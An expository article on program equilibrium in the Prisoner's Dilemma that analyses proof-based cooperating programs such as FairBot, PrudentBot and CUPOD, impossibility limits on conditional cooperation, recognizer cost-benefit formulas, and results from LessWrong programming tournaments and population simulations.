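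Critch and colleagues proved that FairBot and CIMCIC cooperate with each other when their proof budgets are finite but large enough. Suppose that a proof of at most k/2 characters shows that both programs cooperate. Adding c characters to this proof is enough to prove the statements that FairBot and CIMCIC search for. If k is greater than 2c, the extended proofs fit within the budget of k characters, so both programs find them and cooperate. Since a short proof of mutual cooperation would make both programs cooperate, the bounded theorem guarantees that they do so for large k.

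PrudentBot cooperates with CIMCIC for the same reason that it cooperates with its own copies. PA+1 proves that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot only needs a proof in PA that CIMCIC cooperates with PrudentBot, and Löb's theorem shows that this proof exists.

### PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot

The ε-grounded FairBot fails the original PrudentBot's second test however small ε is, because it sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the test to require only that the counterpart provably defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if θ ≤ 1 − ε.

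Suppose θ is 0.95. If ε is 0.01, the ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.99, so it passes, and both programs cooperate and get 3. If ε is 0.1, the probability is only 0.9, and PrudentBot defects. The ε-grounded FairBot then does no better than it would against DefectBot, with 0.9 points on average to PrudentBot's 1.3. (One proposition in Oesterheld's note assigns the boundary case θ = 1 − ε to defection, but its proof and the final theorem both count it as cooperation.)

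PA can prove these claims about probability by counting. Oesterheld treats a random program as a deterministic one that also reads an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/128, the program cooperates when the first seven bits are all 0 and otherwise simulates its counterpart. It defects against DefectBot for 127 of the 128 possible seven-bit beginnings. With θ = 0.95, PrudentBot needs to prove defection for only 122 of them.

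The two developers may choose θ and ε separately, so PrudentBot's developer has to guess how large the other's ε will be. It makes sense to guess high and set a low θ. This doesn't let anyone exploit PrudentBot, because the first test stays the same. With θ = 1/3, PrudentBot accepts every ε that the theorem allows. But a low θ also makes PrudentBot cooperate with some programs that often cooperate with DefectBot, when it might have exploited them for 4 points.

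### FairBot exploits CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but left it as an open problem. CUPOD is FairBot with C and D exchanged, which suggests that the two take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it would be the one to defect. This isn't a proof, because the exchange doesn't change the proof checker that both programs use. A proof about C might be a little shorter than the corresponding proof about D, so one search could succeed while the other reached its limit.

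Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in 2026 by specifying a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which is which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof then gives another valid proof of exactly the same length. They call this transposition, and the rest follows quickly:

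1. FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. Exchanging C and D turns this claim into "FairBot defects against CUPOD", which is what CUPOD tries to prove.
2. If both programs have budget k, either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. FairBot would then have proved a false statement, which a sound proof system rules out.
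4. So both searches fail. FairBot defects by default, and CUPOD cooperates by default.

FairBot gets 4 points and CUPOD gets 0. CUPOD cooperates and FairBot defects, but neither fact has a proof of k symbols or fewer. This is true for every k, so giving both programs more computing time doesn't change the result. CUPOD's developer would get 3 points by submitting FairBot instead.

The argument needs equal budgets, because otherwise the programs are no longer mirror images of each other. It also settles the problem only for this proof system. Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof by computer, so an error in the reasoning is unlikely.

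PrudentBot also defects against CUPOD when they share a large budget. It isn't known whether CUPOD proves this and defects too, or cooperates and gets 0. When CUPOD plays CIMCIC, three outcomes remain possible: both cooperate, both defect, or CIMCIC exploits CUPOD.

None of the three works covers the other two pairs marked with a question mark, but we can partly infer the outcomes from the definitions. CliqueBot defects against CUPOD because their source code differs. With a large enough budget, CUPOD can prove that CliqueBot defects, so both should defect.

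The outcome against the ε-grounded FairBot depends on what probability of defection CUPOD must prove before it defects. If it must prove that defection is certain, it cooperates, because the ε-grounded FairBot is never certain to defect. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too. But suppose that CUPOD only needs to prove a probability of at least 0.9, and that ε is 0.01. Such a proof would make CUPOD defect, and the ε-grounded FairBot would then defect with probability 0.99. By Löb's theorem the proof exists, so CUPOD defects.

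### Other corrections to the 2022 results

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper's analysis of DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the counterpart's defection. Critch and colleagues claimed, as an easy example, that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate. In fact, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program. A proof that DIMCID defects is also a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the counterpart defects", because the first half of that statement would be false. So a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem it does. This also answers an open question by showing that FairBot and DIMCID defect against each other.

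DIMCID isn't in the table, so these two results don't change it, but two others do affect it. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the outcome of CUPOD against CIMCIC depends on the length of certain proofs, but they did not determine which of the three possible outcomes occurs. They also wrote a PrudentBot with a finite budget, which Critch and colleagues had asked for, but could not determine whether it cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC or copies of itself. The asterisks in the table are there because of these open questions.

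Proving that a proof search fails may take a longer proof than any the search checks. For example, a program could search, with budget k, for a proof that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof within budget k shows that it defects.

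Before PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, it must prove that FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail. When both programs have budget k, PrudentBot must show in at most k symbols that another search of length k finds nothing. Doing so would settle the open problem in logic of whether a proof system can show in about n symbols that it cannot derive a contradiction in up to n symbols. If no such short proof exists, PrudentBot defects against FairBot, CIMCIC and its own copies.

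Duclaux and colleagues write that programs with finite budgets can move to a larger budget but not to a stronger proof system. This is true in their setting, where every search uses the same system. But the original PrudentBot ran its second test in PA+1, where the consistency of PA is an axiom. A finite-budget PrudentBot that still used PA+1 for the second test should be able to cooperate with the others, though its developer would have to write out the proof and check the lengths.

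PrudentBot's cooperation with the ε-grounded FairBot doesn't have this problem. The ε-grounded FairBot runs DefectBot and copies its action, so PrudentBot doesn't need to prove that any search fails.

### How far the theorem reaches

Even where cooperation has been proved for finite budgets, developers can't tell from the proofs what budget to use. The proofs show that the programs cooperate above some threshold, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that they don't compute it. Below the threshold, the proof-based programs may defect against each other.

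The ε-grounded FairBot needs enough time as well. If it defects whenever a simulation exceeds a time limit, FairBot has to prove that its own search will finish within that limit. Otherwise, "if FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot" may be false. Two programs that the table lists as cooperating could therefore defect if one developer set a one-second limit and the other wrote a search that takes a minute.

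The theorem also assumes that each program reads the other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a probability for each program the counterpart might be. Their version of FairBot cooperates if the possible counterparts that provably cooperate have a total probability of at least α. Unlike the original FairBot, it can be exploited, because the real counterpart may be one of the others. If each player can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, mutual defection is the only possible outcome of a program equilibrium without mixing.

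They also ran an experiment with a library of eight programs, using payoffs equivalent to the ones here. With α = 0.8, full cooperation first became an equilibrium when information about the counterpart's behavior removed 48% of the uncertainty about its identity. With α = 1, full cooperation required complete certainty. So programs may be able to cooperate without knowing each other's exact code. But the library included only FairBot and CUPOD of the five programs in the theorem, so the experiment doesn't show whether the four schemes would still cooperate with each other. The thresholds also depend on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes are unproven.

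The last assumption is that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. None of the programs uses the payoffs, so the proofs that they return C would work for any game with two actions labeled C and D. The payoffs determine whether that outcome is desirable and an equilibrium.

Games with more than two actions raise new difficulties. Critch and colleagues describe a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives 1 and mutual encroachment gives 0. A sensible program would aim for mutual cooperation first and mutual defection second, and encroach only if neither is available. They left open how to build such a program with finite proof searches, because the second search must depend on the failure of the first.

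Oesterheld notes in the AXRP interview that some games may have different kinds of cooperation, and that a program should ideally still do well if its counterpart cooperates in slightly the wrong way. He says researchers have not formally defined this kind of robustness, and that it is unclear, for example, how severely a program should punish a counterpart that defects 5% more often. These questions do not arise for the theorem because the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one way to cooperate.

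## Why no program can cooperate with every conditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates with four of the schemes in the table above but not with CliqueBot. No program, however long, can cooperate with every counterpart that sometimes cooperates, because different counterparts can set contradictory conditions and because every program has some counterparts that are too hard for it to analyze. A designer therefore has to choose which cooperators to give up.

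### Excluding a single program

Barasz and colleagues need only one line to show that no program does best against every counterpart. Take any program X, and suppose another developer writes this:

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if counterpart_code == text_of_X:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

For any program X, there is a program that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 point against it, while any other program gets 3 by cooperating or 4 by defecting. So no program does best against every opponent.

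DefectBot exploits this counterpart, so one might object that a sensible designer wouldn't care about losing it. But a small change makes it safe:

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if counterpart_code == text_of_X:
        return "D"
    if find_proof("counterpart(me) == C", budget=k):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

This program is FairBot, except that it always defects against an opponent whose text is X's. It contains X's whole text, so it is longer than X and the exception doesn't apply to its own copies. A short proof shows that their text isn't X's, so the argument for FairBot still holds, and the program cooperates with its copies if its budget is large enough. So for every program there is an unexploitable conditional cooperator that will never cooperate with it.

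The way a program identifies the opponent it excludes may affect whether other programs cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues study CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CUPOD. It checks for CUPOD by searching for a proof that the opponent's source code is identical to CUPOD's. Against FairBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. FairBot can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates only by proving that the search fails, and whether such a proof fits within the same budget depends on the open problem that also affects PrudentBot. If it doesn't fit, FairBot defects and gets 4. Comparing the source code directly avoids this problem.

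X's developer could escape a text comparison by adding a comment to X. However, programs can also exclude others based on how those others behave. Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as, roughly, a program whose action depends only on what it can prove about its counterpart's behavior towards it and towards certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't, because it reacts to comments and spacing. If two modal agents act differently towards some modal agent W, then a third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. The third agent only has to check, in a strong enough proof system, whether its counterpart provably cooperates with W.

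### Contradictory conditions

TrollBot is the version of this test in which W is DefectBot. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that its counterpart cooperates with DefectBot, whereas PrudentBot requires a proof that its counterpart defects against DefectBot. No program can meet both conditions, so no program can get both bots to cooperate. For example, TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot but not with FairBot, while PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but not with CooperateBot.

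This is an easy choice for a developer who wants an unexploitable program. DefectBot exploits anything that cooperates with it, so no unexploitable program can pass TrollBot's test. TrollBot fails the test too, so it defects against its own copies. TrollBot is also easy to exploit because it never checks how its counterpart will treat it. A program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against everyone else gets 4 points from TrollBot.

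The choice is harder when both sides offer real cooperation. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of different CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". We can make the war explicit with two cliques, Red and Blue. A Red program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with Red and defect against Blue, and a Blue program does the reverse. It doesn't matter whether they find this out by proof, simulation or a list of approved texts. A newcomer has four options:

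| The newcomer cooperates with | Points against Red | Points against Blue | Total in 60 games against Red and 40 against Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 3 | 1 | 220 |
| Blue only | 1 | 3 | 180 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating with both cliques is the newcomer's worst option, because each clique defects against any program that cooperates with the other. The newcomer should cooperate only with the clique it is likely to meet more often. Better proof searches or faster simulations wouldn't help, since the newcomer can already predict exactly what both cliques will do.

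### WaitFairBot

Some counterparts have consistent conditions but are too hard to reason about. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. Just as PA+1 adds the consistency of PA as an axiom, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on up to PA+K. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the counterpart cooperates. As a formula:

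WaitFairBot_K(X) = C ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K) = C).

Here ⊥ is a contradiction and □ᴷ means K boxes in a row, so ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is the claim that PA+K is consistent. To prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates, a counterpart has to prove this claim, which PA+K itself can't prove.

Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K for every large enough K. They only sketch a proof, but we can fill it in by working out the actions of modal agents in rounds. In each round, a statement counts as provable if it was true in all earlier rounds. In round 0 there are no earlier rounds, so everything counts as provable. The actions eventually stop changing, and the programs really take the actions on which they settle. For K = 2:

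| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against WaitFairBot₂ | C | D | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot₂ against FairBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot₂ against CooperateBot | D | D | D | C | C |

1. The claim ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is false in rounds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone in those rounds.
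2. A modal agent can't yet distinguish it from DefectBot, so it treats both in the same way.
3. Suppose the modal agent has settled on defecting against DefectBot by round n, and K is at least n. Then it defects against WaitFairBot_K in round K.
4. From round K+1 onward, WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if its counterpart cooperated in every earlier round from round K on. The modal agent didn't, so WaitFairBot_K defects forever.

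A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) cooperates with WaitFairBot_K but fails against a WaitFairBot with a larger K, so no finite increase in the strength of the proof system is enough for the whole family. CooperateBot reaches mutual cooperation with all of them, but it is exploitable.

The theorem applies only to modal agents. A program that is not a modal agent can recognize the standard text of WaitFairBot, for any value of K, and cooperate. PA can verify this, so every WaitFairBot written in the standard way cooperates in return. Comparing text works here where proofs about behavior fail, but it stops working if someone writes WaitFairBot differently.

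### What no algorithm can decide

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that a program can't even recognize every counterpart that would cooperate with it. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide a question about what programs compute unless the answer is the same for all programs. Questions about a program's text can still be decidable, which is why CliqueBot's test works.

We can prove the case that matters here directly. Let M be any program that takes no input, and consider this counterpart:

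```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    run_to_the_end(M)
    return run(counterpart_code, my_code)
```

If M stops, the counterpart copies the other player's action. If M runs forever, the default action, D, applies. Suppose some program always returns an answer, is unexploitable, and cooperates with every such counterpart whose M stops. It must defect when M runs forever, or it would be exploited. Its action would therefore show whether any given M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every M, so no such program exists.

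So an unexploitable program that always returns an answer must defect against some counterparts that would have cooperated. This limits its coverage but not its safety, because it can defect whenever it can't establish that a counterpart would cooperate. The argument doesn't apply to a program that may run forever, which could simulate these counterparts but would be unusable in practice.

Rubinstein describes a machine that nobody can predict. It finds its own description in a list of all machines, computes what the other machine will output when given that description, and then outputs something else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a machine would defect against any program that cooperates with it and cooperate with any program that defects, so no program can match its action. This doesn't reduce any program's coverage, because mutual cooperation with this machine is impossible.

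Economists found related limits before anyone had proposed FairBot. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. This rules out a program that plays every game perfectly, but not one that is perfect at choosing an action in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, since, as Rubinstein notes, a perfectly rational player exists in any game with a dominant strategy. The exception doesn't extend to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) shows that some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

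Canning (1992) shows in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* that an algorithm can play rationally if it faces only rational algorithms in a suitable class of solvable games. Rational play is also possible on many other combinations of games and opponents, but each combination needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them. This rules out a universal solution but not a program designed for a stated list of opponents.

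### How much the odd cases matter

Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a naturally occurring TrollBot. They expect some programs to ignore their counterparts, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, and others to respond to predictions of their counterparts' actions, as FairBot and PrudentBot do. They consider PrudentBot "good enough" for such a population, but they have no formal version of this argument.

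The argument is convincing for programs that exclude one particular victim. Their developers must know enough about X to identify it, and by excluding it they get 1 point instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. A developer would need a reason outside the game to do this, such as a wish to damage a competitor. TrollBot is also an unlikely choice, since it can be exploited and doesn't cooperate with its own copies.

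But programs designed with good motives can also fail to cooperate. *Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post, proposes a program that would exploit CooperateBot without using PrudentBot's test against DefectBot. The post avoids that test because a counterpart might notice that facing DefectBot is strange and behave unusually. The proposed program uses a weak and a strong proof system instead. It defects if the weak system proves that the counterpart cooperates, and otherwise cooperates if the strong system proves it. The weak system can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so the program defects against it.

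Neither this program nor FairBot is spiteful, yet they may defect against each other. Suppose the weak system is PA, which FairBot also uses. To prove that the program cooperates, FairBot must first prove that PA has no proof that FairBot cooperates. PA can't prove this, for the same reason that PrudentBot's second test needs PA+1. So FairBot defects, and the program does too. One commenter on the post thought that a design that fails to cooperate with FairBot in this way has "gone too far" in defecting against obvious cooperators.

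Restricting attention to sensible opponents doesn't remove every theoretical obstacle, because Anderlini's impossibility result also holds when all the machines are "economically optimizing". Rubinstein, however, doubts that such results explain much about the limits of rationality, and thinks ordinary limits on time, size and the ability to compute matter more. For a developer, the practical version of WaitFairBot is a conditional cooperator whose code takes an hour to analyze when the developer's program has only a second.

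### A target that one program can reach

The developer can instead list the schemes that the program might meet and look for the largest set that one program can satisfy. Two schemes conflict only if no program could reach mutual cooperation with both. A table of which schemes cooperate with each other isn't enough to identify these conflicts, because two programs that defect against each other may both cooperate with a third. For example, a PrudentBot whose θ is too high defects against the ε-grounded FairBot, but FairBot cooperates with both.

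The following conflict graph covers five schemes. A line joins two schemes that conflict, and PrudentBot's θ is at most 1 − ε.

```
                       CliqueBot
         ________________|________________
        |          |           |          |
     FairBot   ε-grounded  PrudentBot--TrollBot
                FairBot
```

CliqueBot conflicts with the other four because it cooperates only with its own text, and any program with that text defects against them. PrudentBot conflicts with TrollBot because they require opposite behavior toward DefectBot. The remaining five pairs don't conflict, since FairBot gets cooperation from FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and PrudentBot, and CooperateBot gets it from FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and TrollBot.

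The largest sets without a conflict therefore contain three schemes, and there are two of them:

- FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and PrudentBot
- FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and TrollBot

The two sets are the same size, but the one with TrollBot requires a program that provably cooperates with DefectBot, so a developer who wants to avoid exploitation should choose the one with PrudentBot. Replacing TrollBot with CIMCIC gives the five schemes that Oesterheld compared, and the largest set then contains all of them except CliqueBot. A computer can easily check every subset, since there are only 32 for five schemes and about a million for 20. Counting schemes treats them all as equally common, but "Deciding which schemes to support" allows their frequencies to differ.

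A set of schemes may be impossible to satisfy even if no two of them conflict. For example, a program might reject only counterparts that cooperate with both FairBot and CIMCIC. A counterpart may be able to satisfy any two of these three schemes, but none can satisfy all three. The developer therefore has to find a program that cooperates with the whole set. For Oesterheld's four compatible schemes, any one of the four does so if the proof searches are unlimited. With finite budgets, the ε-grounded FairBot is the safest choice for cooperating with all four, because its cooperation with the others doesn't depend on the open question about PrudentBot. However, defectors can exploit it with probability ε.

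## Deciding which schemes to support

Even after excluding conflicting schemes, a developer may not want to support all the rest. Every recognizer takes time to run and may contain a mistake, and some schemes are so rare that supporting them gains almost nothing. We can use the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma to compare these drawbacks with the gains from supporting a scheme, measuring both in points per encounter.

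### What one more recognizer is worth

Suppose a program defects whenever none of its recognizers accepts the counterpart. A new recognizer can help by turning mutual defection into mutual cooperation, which raises the program's payoff from 1 to 3. It can also do harm by accepting a counterpart that defects anyway, which lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. Let q be the share of encounters in which the recognizer helps, r the share in which it does this harm, and c its running cost in points per encounter. Its value is then

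2q − r − c.

If q is 0.05, r is 0.02 and c is 0.01, the recognizer adds 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.07 points per encounter, so it is worth having even though it accepts two defectors for every five cooperators it gains. A sound recognizer has r = 0, so it is worth having whenever the points it gains from cooperation exceed c.

The developer should measure q and r on the whole program, with and without the recognizer. If adding the recognizer makes some old partners stop cooperating, each of those encounters loses 2 points and cancels out one of the gains in q. The formula also leaves out counterparts that cooperate whatever the program does. The program gets 3 points for accepting one of these, when it could have had 4 by defecting.

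The value of r may change. Perhaps only 2% of encounters are with defectors that happen to pass the test, until someone publishes the flaw and other developers write agents that exploit it. If r rises to 0.15, the recognizer is worth 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.01 = −0.06, and the developer should remove it. With these values of q and c, the break-even point is r = 0.09.

If such a flaw is public for a fraction p of all encounters, the recognizer's average value is 0.07 − 0.13p, which is positive as long as p is below about 54%. An imperfect recognizer can therefore be a reasonable choice for a developer who can withdraw it within a day, but it is a much worse choice in a program that nobody can change after release.

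### Choosing when the mix is unknown

Developers rarely know how common each kind of counterpart is, but if they can put rough probabilities on several possible mixes, they only need the average mix. For example, if q is equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.02, the expected value is the same as if q were certainly 0.05, because the formula is linear. This shortcut fails when the developer's own choice changes the mix, as when a flaw attracts defectors. The developer then has to calculate the value before and after the change separately.

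One way to choose is as follows:

1. List the counterparts that the program might meet. Include programs that ignore their input, programs with bugs, and a remainder that no recognizer will win over.
2. Estimate the share of each, and write down a second, hostile mix in which defectors know every weakness of the program.
3. Start with one sound recognizer that has broad coverage, such as FairBot's proof search.
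4. Calculate 2q − r − c for each remaining candidate, given the recognizers already in the program, and add the best one if its value is positive.
5. Recalculate all the values after each addition, and stop when none is positive.
6. Repeat the calculation with the hostile mix. Drop any recognizer whose expected loss there outweighs its gain in the ordinary mix.

The recalculation in step 5 matters because recognizers overlap. Suppose recognizer A is worth 0.07, as in the first example. Recognizer B has q = 0.04, r = 0.01 and c = 0.02, so it is worth 0.05 alone. Adding the two values gives 0.12. But if A already gets cooperation from three quarters of the cooperators that B would, B's q falls to 0.01 when the program also uses A. If B still admits different defectors from A, it now adds 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so the program does better with A alone.

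More generally, let q′ be the share of encounters in which each recognizer alone would have produced cooperation, and r′ the share in which both admit the same defector. Together, the two recognizers are worth the sum of their separate values minus (2q′ − r′), which is less than the sum unless r′ is at least twice q′.

The proof-based schemes can overlap almost completely. Duclaux and colleagues found that CIMCIC takes the same action as FairBot against all eight programs in their main library. A developer who already had FairBot's test and expected to encounter only those eight programs would gain nothing by adding CIMCIC's test, and running it would take extra computation.

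Adding one recognizer at a time can also miss a good combination. For example, two proof-based recognizers might need the same proof library, which is worth including for both together but not for either alone. With 20 candidates or fewer, a computer can calculate the value of every combination.

### What designers have submitted

Public tournaments are some of the only evidence about which programs people write for this game. Alex Mennen ran one on the forum LessWrong in 2013. Each entrant submitted a function in the programming language Scheme. Every function played every other once, receiving the other's source code as input and having ten seconds to answer. The highest total score won half a bitcoin. A function that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if it had played against a defector.

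There were 21 entries. According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013), the top three all ignored their counterpart's code and acted at random. This was partly luck. A commenter ran the whole tournament another 100 times, and the order changed:

| Entry | Official score | Mean score in 100 repeats | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated only with the three CooperateBots |
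| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Simulated its counterpart, but defected in every official game |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Defected at random, 80% of the time |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Defected at random, half the time |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Defected at random, half the time |
| Three CooperateBots | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.06 to 26.12 | Always cooperated |

The three CooperateBots behaved identically, yet their official scores differed by as much as 4 points, and the winner's margin was only 1 point. The repeated runs are therefore much better evidence than the official ranking, and the two programs that scored highest in them almost never cooperated.

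Oesterheld remembers a winner that contained the right words and defected anyway, which fits selbram's program better than the official winner. One entry cooperated with selbram's program because the word "quine" appeared in its code. Selbram had written the program to copy its counterpart's simulated action, with an extra check that the counterpart reproduced its own source properly. He expected many similar programs and a lot of mutual cooperation, but because of the check, his program never cooperated.

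Other clever entries failed too. The user nshepperd wrote a relative of PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran code. HonoreDB found bugs in their program shortly before the deadline and cut most of it. Another entrant noticed that their simple program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but didn't bother to change it.

One commenter thought that the serious entrants had focused on outwitting each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. Another entrant partly disagreed, replying that some programs were designed to spare the simple ones in order to look cooperative to the complex ones. Both accounts suggest that a developer should give simple and broken programs a large share of the expected mix. In a pool of 20 opponents, q = 0.05 is a single program, so a recognizer for a scheme that nobody has submitted does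 more harm than good, however elegant the scheme is.

A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, had eleven entries. The programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could simulate each other before each move. One entry, AnderBot, didn't simulate its opponents. It cooperated on the first turn, played tit for tat for the next ten, and then defected for the rest of the game.

The prediction-market site Manifold held a tournament for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. One entry counted the 1s and 0s in the other program's code, presumably because programs returned 1 to cooperate and 0 to defect. Filan, who took part, says in the AXRP interview that some people wrote quite smart programs within the limit. Each person could submit three programs, and people could bet on the winner. Filan realized too late that the best plan was to submit two helpers that cooperated only with his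 main program, and then bet on that program. Such helpers would defect against any other program, even one that recognized several cooperation schemes.

These tournaments are a poor guide to how developers would behave with more at stake. Most entrants were writing for fun, some in a language they barely knew. A prize for first place also rewards programs whose scores vary a lot, which favors random play, whereas developers who keep the points should care about their average score. The incentive to help one program beat all the others would also disappear if everyone kept their own points.

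### Whether to refuse unconditional cooperators

Nobody submitted a plain DefectBot in 2013, but three people submitted CooperateBot. One had read the discussion beforehand and guessed that the other programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot but fail to cooperate with each other. Another didn't really know Scheme, and his Python simulation of many of the proposed strategies had ranked CooperateBot fairly high.

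Barasz and colleagues, as we saw with PrudentBot, would defect against CooperateBots, while Oesterheld worries that this loses the cooperation of programs that reward kindness to them. We can put both views into one formula. Let u be the share of CooperateBots, and j the share of counterparts that would cooperate with the program only if it spared them. Refusing gains 1 point in the first case and loses 2 in the second. A test such as PrudentBot's also has a running cost c, and it wrongly rejects a share h of good partners because it cannot prove how they treat DefectBot. Refusing is therefore worth

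u − 2j − 2h − c.

With u = 0.15, as in the 2013 tournament, and 0.01 for each of the others, refusing gains 0.10 points per encounter. With u = 0.02 it loses 0.03. So the disagreement is largely about how common the two kinds of counterpart are. (If the developer cares about the person behind the CooperateBot, the payoff of 4 is too high to begin with.)

The 2013 entrants also argued about this. Nshepperd had planned to defect against programs that cooperate with DefectBot, but dropped the plan for fear of losing the cooperation of programs that reward kindness. After seeing three CooperateBots in the results, he thought dropping it had been a mistake.

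Quinn's program illustrates a weakness in rewarding kindness to CooperateBots. It cooperated with them and defected against everyone else, which was meant to fool programs that test for such kindness. One commenter argued against these tests in general, because if real CooperateBots are rare, a program gives up little by cooperating with them to look cooperative. A sensible counterpart should therefore test something harder to fake. This answers only part of Oesterheld's worry, since a counterpart could require both kindness to CooperateBot and a proof that the program will cooperate with the counterpart itself. Quinn's program would fail that combined test, but so would PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot.

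Duclaux and colleagues studied two simulation-based programs that provide some evidence for Oesterheld's side. TitForTatBot simulates its counterpart against CooperateBot and copies the counterpart's move. EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot, including CooperateBot. When the two meet, TitForTatBot's simulation shows EBot defecting against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects, while EBot cooperates and gets 0. TitForTatBot survived to the end in 985 of 1,000 simulated populations, and EBot survived in none. But EBot does badly partly because it lacks PrudentBot's protection against exploitation, and none of the simulated populations contained PrudentBot.

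### Whether generous programs are unstable

Programs that cooperate with CooperateBots may leave a population open to exploitation later. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot gets 3 points from every game, just as a FairBot does. CooperateBots can therefore spread by chance, and if proof searches reduce a program's payoff at all, CooperateBots do slightly better. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can exploit them and spread, and the population might end in mutual defection. CliqueBots don't have this weakness, because they defect against CooperateBots as well.

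If CooperateBots make up a share x of a population that otherwise consists of FairBots, a DefectBot earns 4 points from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, or 1 + 3x on average. The others earn 3, so DefectBots gain ground only when x is above 2/3.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated how populations of programs change over time when each program can read the other's exact code. They used replicator dynamics, in which a program's share grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs in their library, and every one reached full cooperation:

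| Programs left at the end | Populations |
|---|---|
| FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| FairBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| FairBot alone | 8 |
| FairBot and CooperateBot | 7 |

CooperateBots survived alongside FairBots in 962 of the 1,000 populations without bringing cooperation down. FairBot was present in all 1,000, with a final share of at least 15%. It is also the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium of this library, always with a probability of at least 1/9.

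Full cooperation was less certain in some variations of the setup. With two added programs that each cooperate with everyone except one proof-based program, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One of them defects only against FairBot, so a DefectBot scores 4 points against it but a FairBot scores only 1. Adding two more proof-based programs, one of them CIMCIC, brought the figure back to 100%. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about two unproven pairings, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation, and the remaining 41 were still defecting at the end of a very long run.

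None of this fully answers the objection, because the simulations include neither random mutations nor a payoff penalty for computation. Once only cooperators remain, they all earn 3 points and their shares stop changing, so CooperateBots cannot drift past the threshold. The simulations suggest that a population that crossed it would often recover. If a share f are FairBots and the rest are DefectBots, a FairBot earns 1 + 2f while a DefectBot earns 1. The FairBot share therefore grows from any positive value, or from any value above c/2 if proof search lowers their payoff by c. When f is tiny, this growth is very slow, and in a small population the last FairBots could disappear before they recover.

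*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) finds a related fragility when players see some of a partner's past actions instead of code. In that setting, a few players with fixed behavior can undo several earlier schemes for sustaining cooperation.

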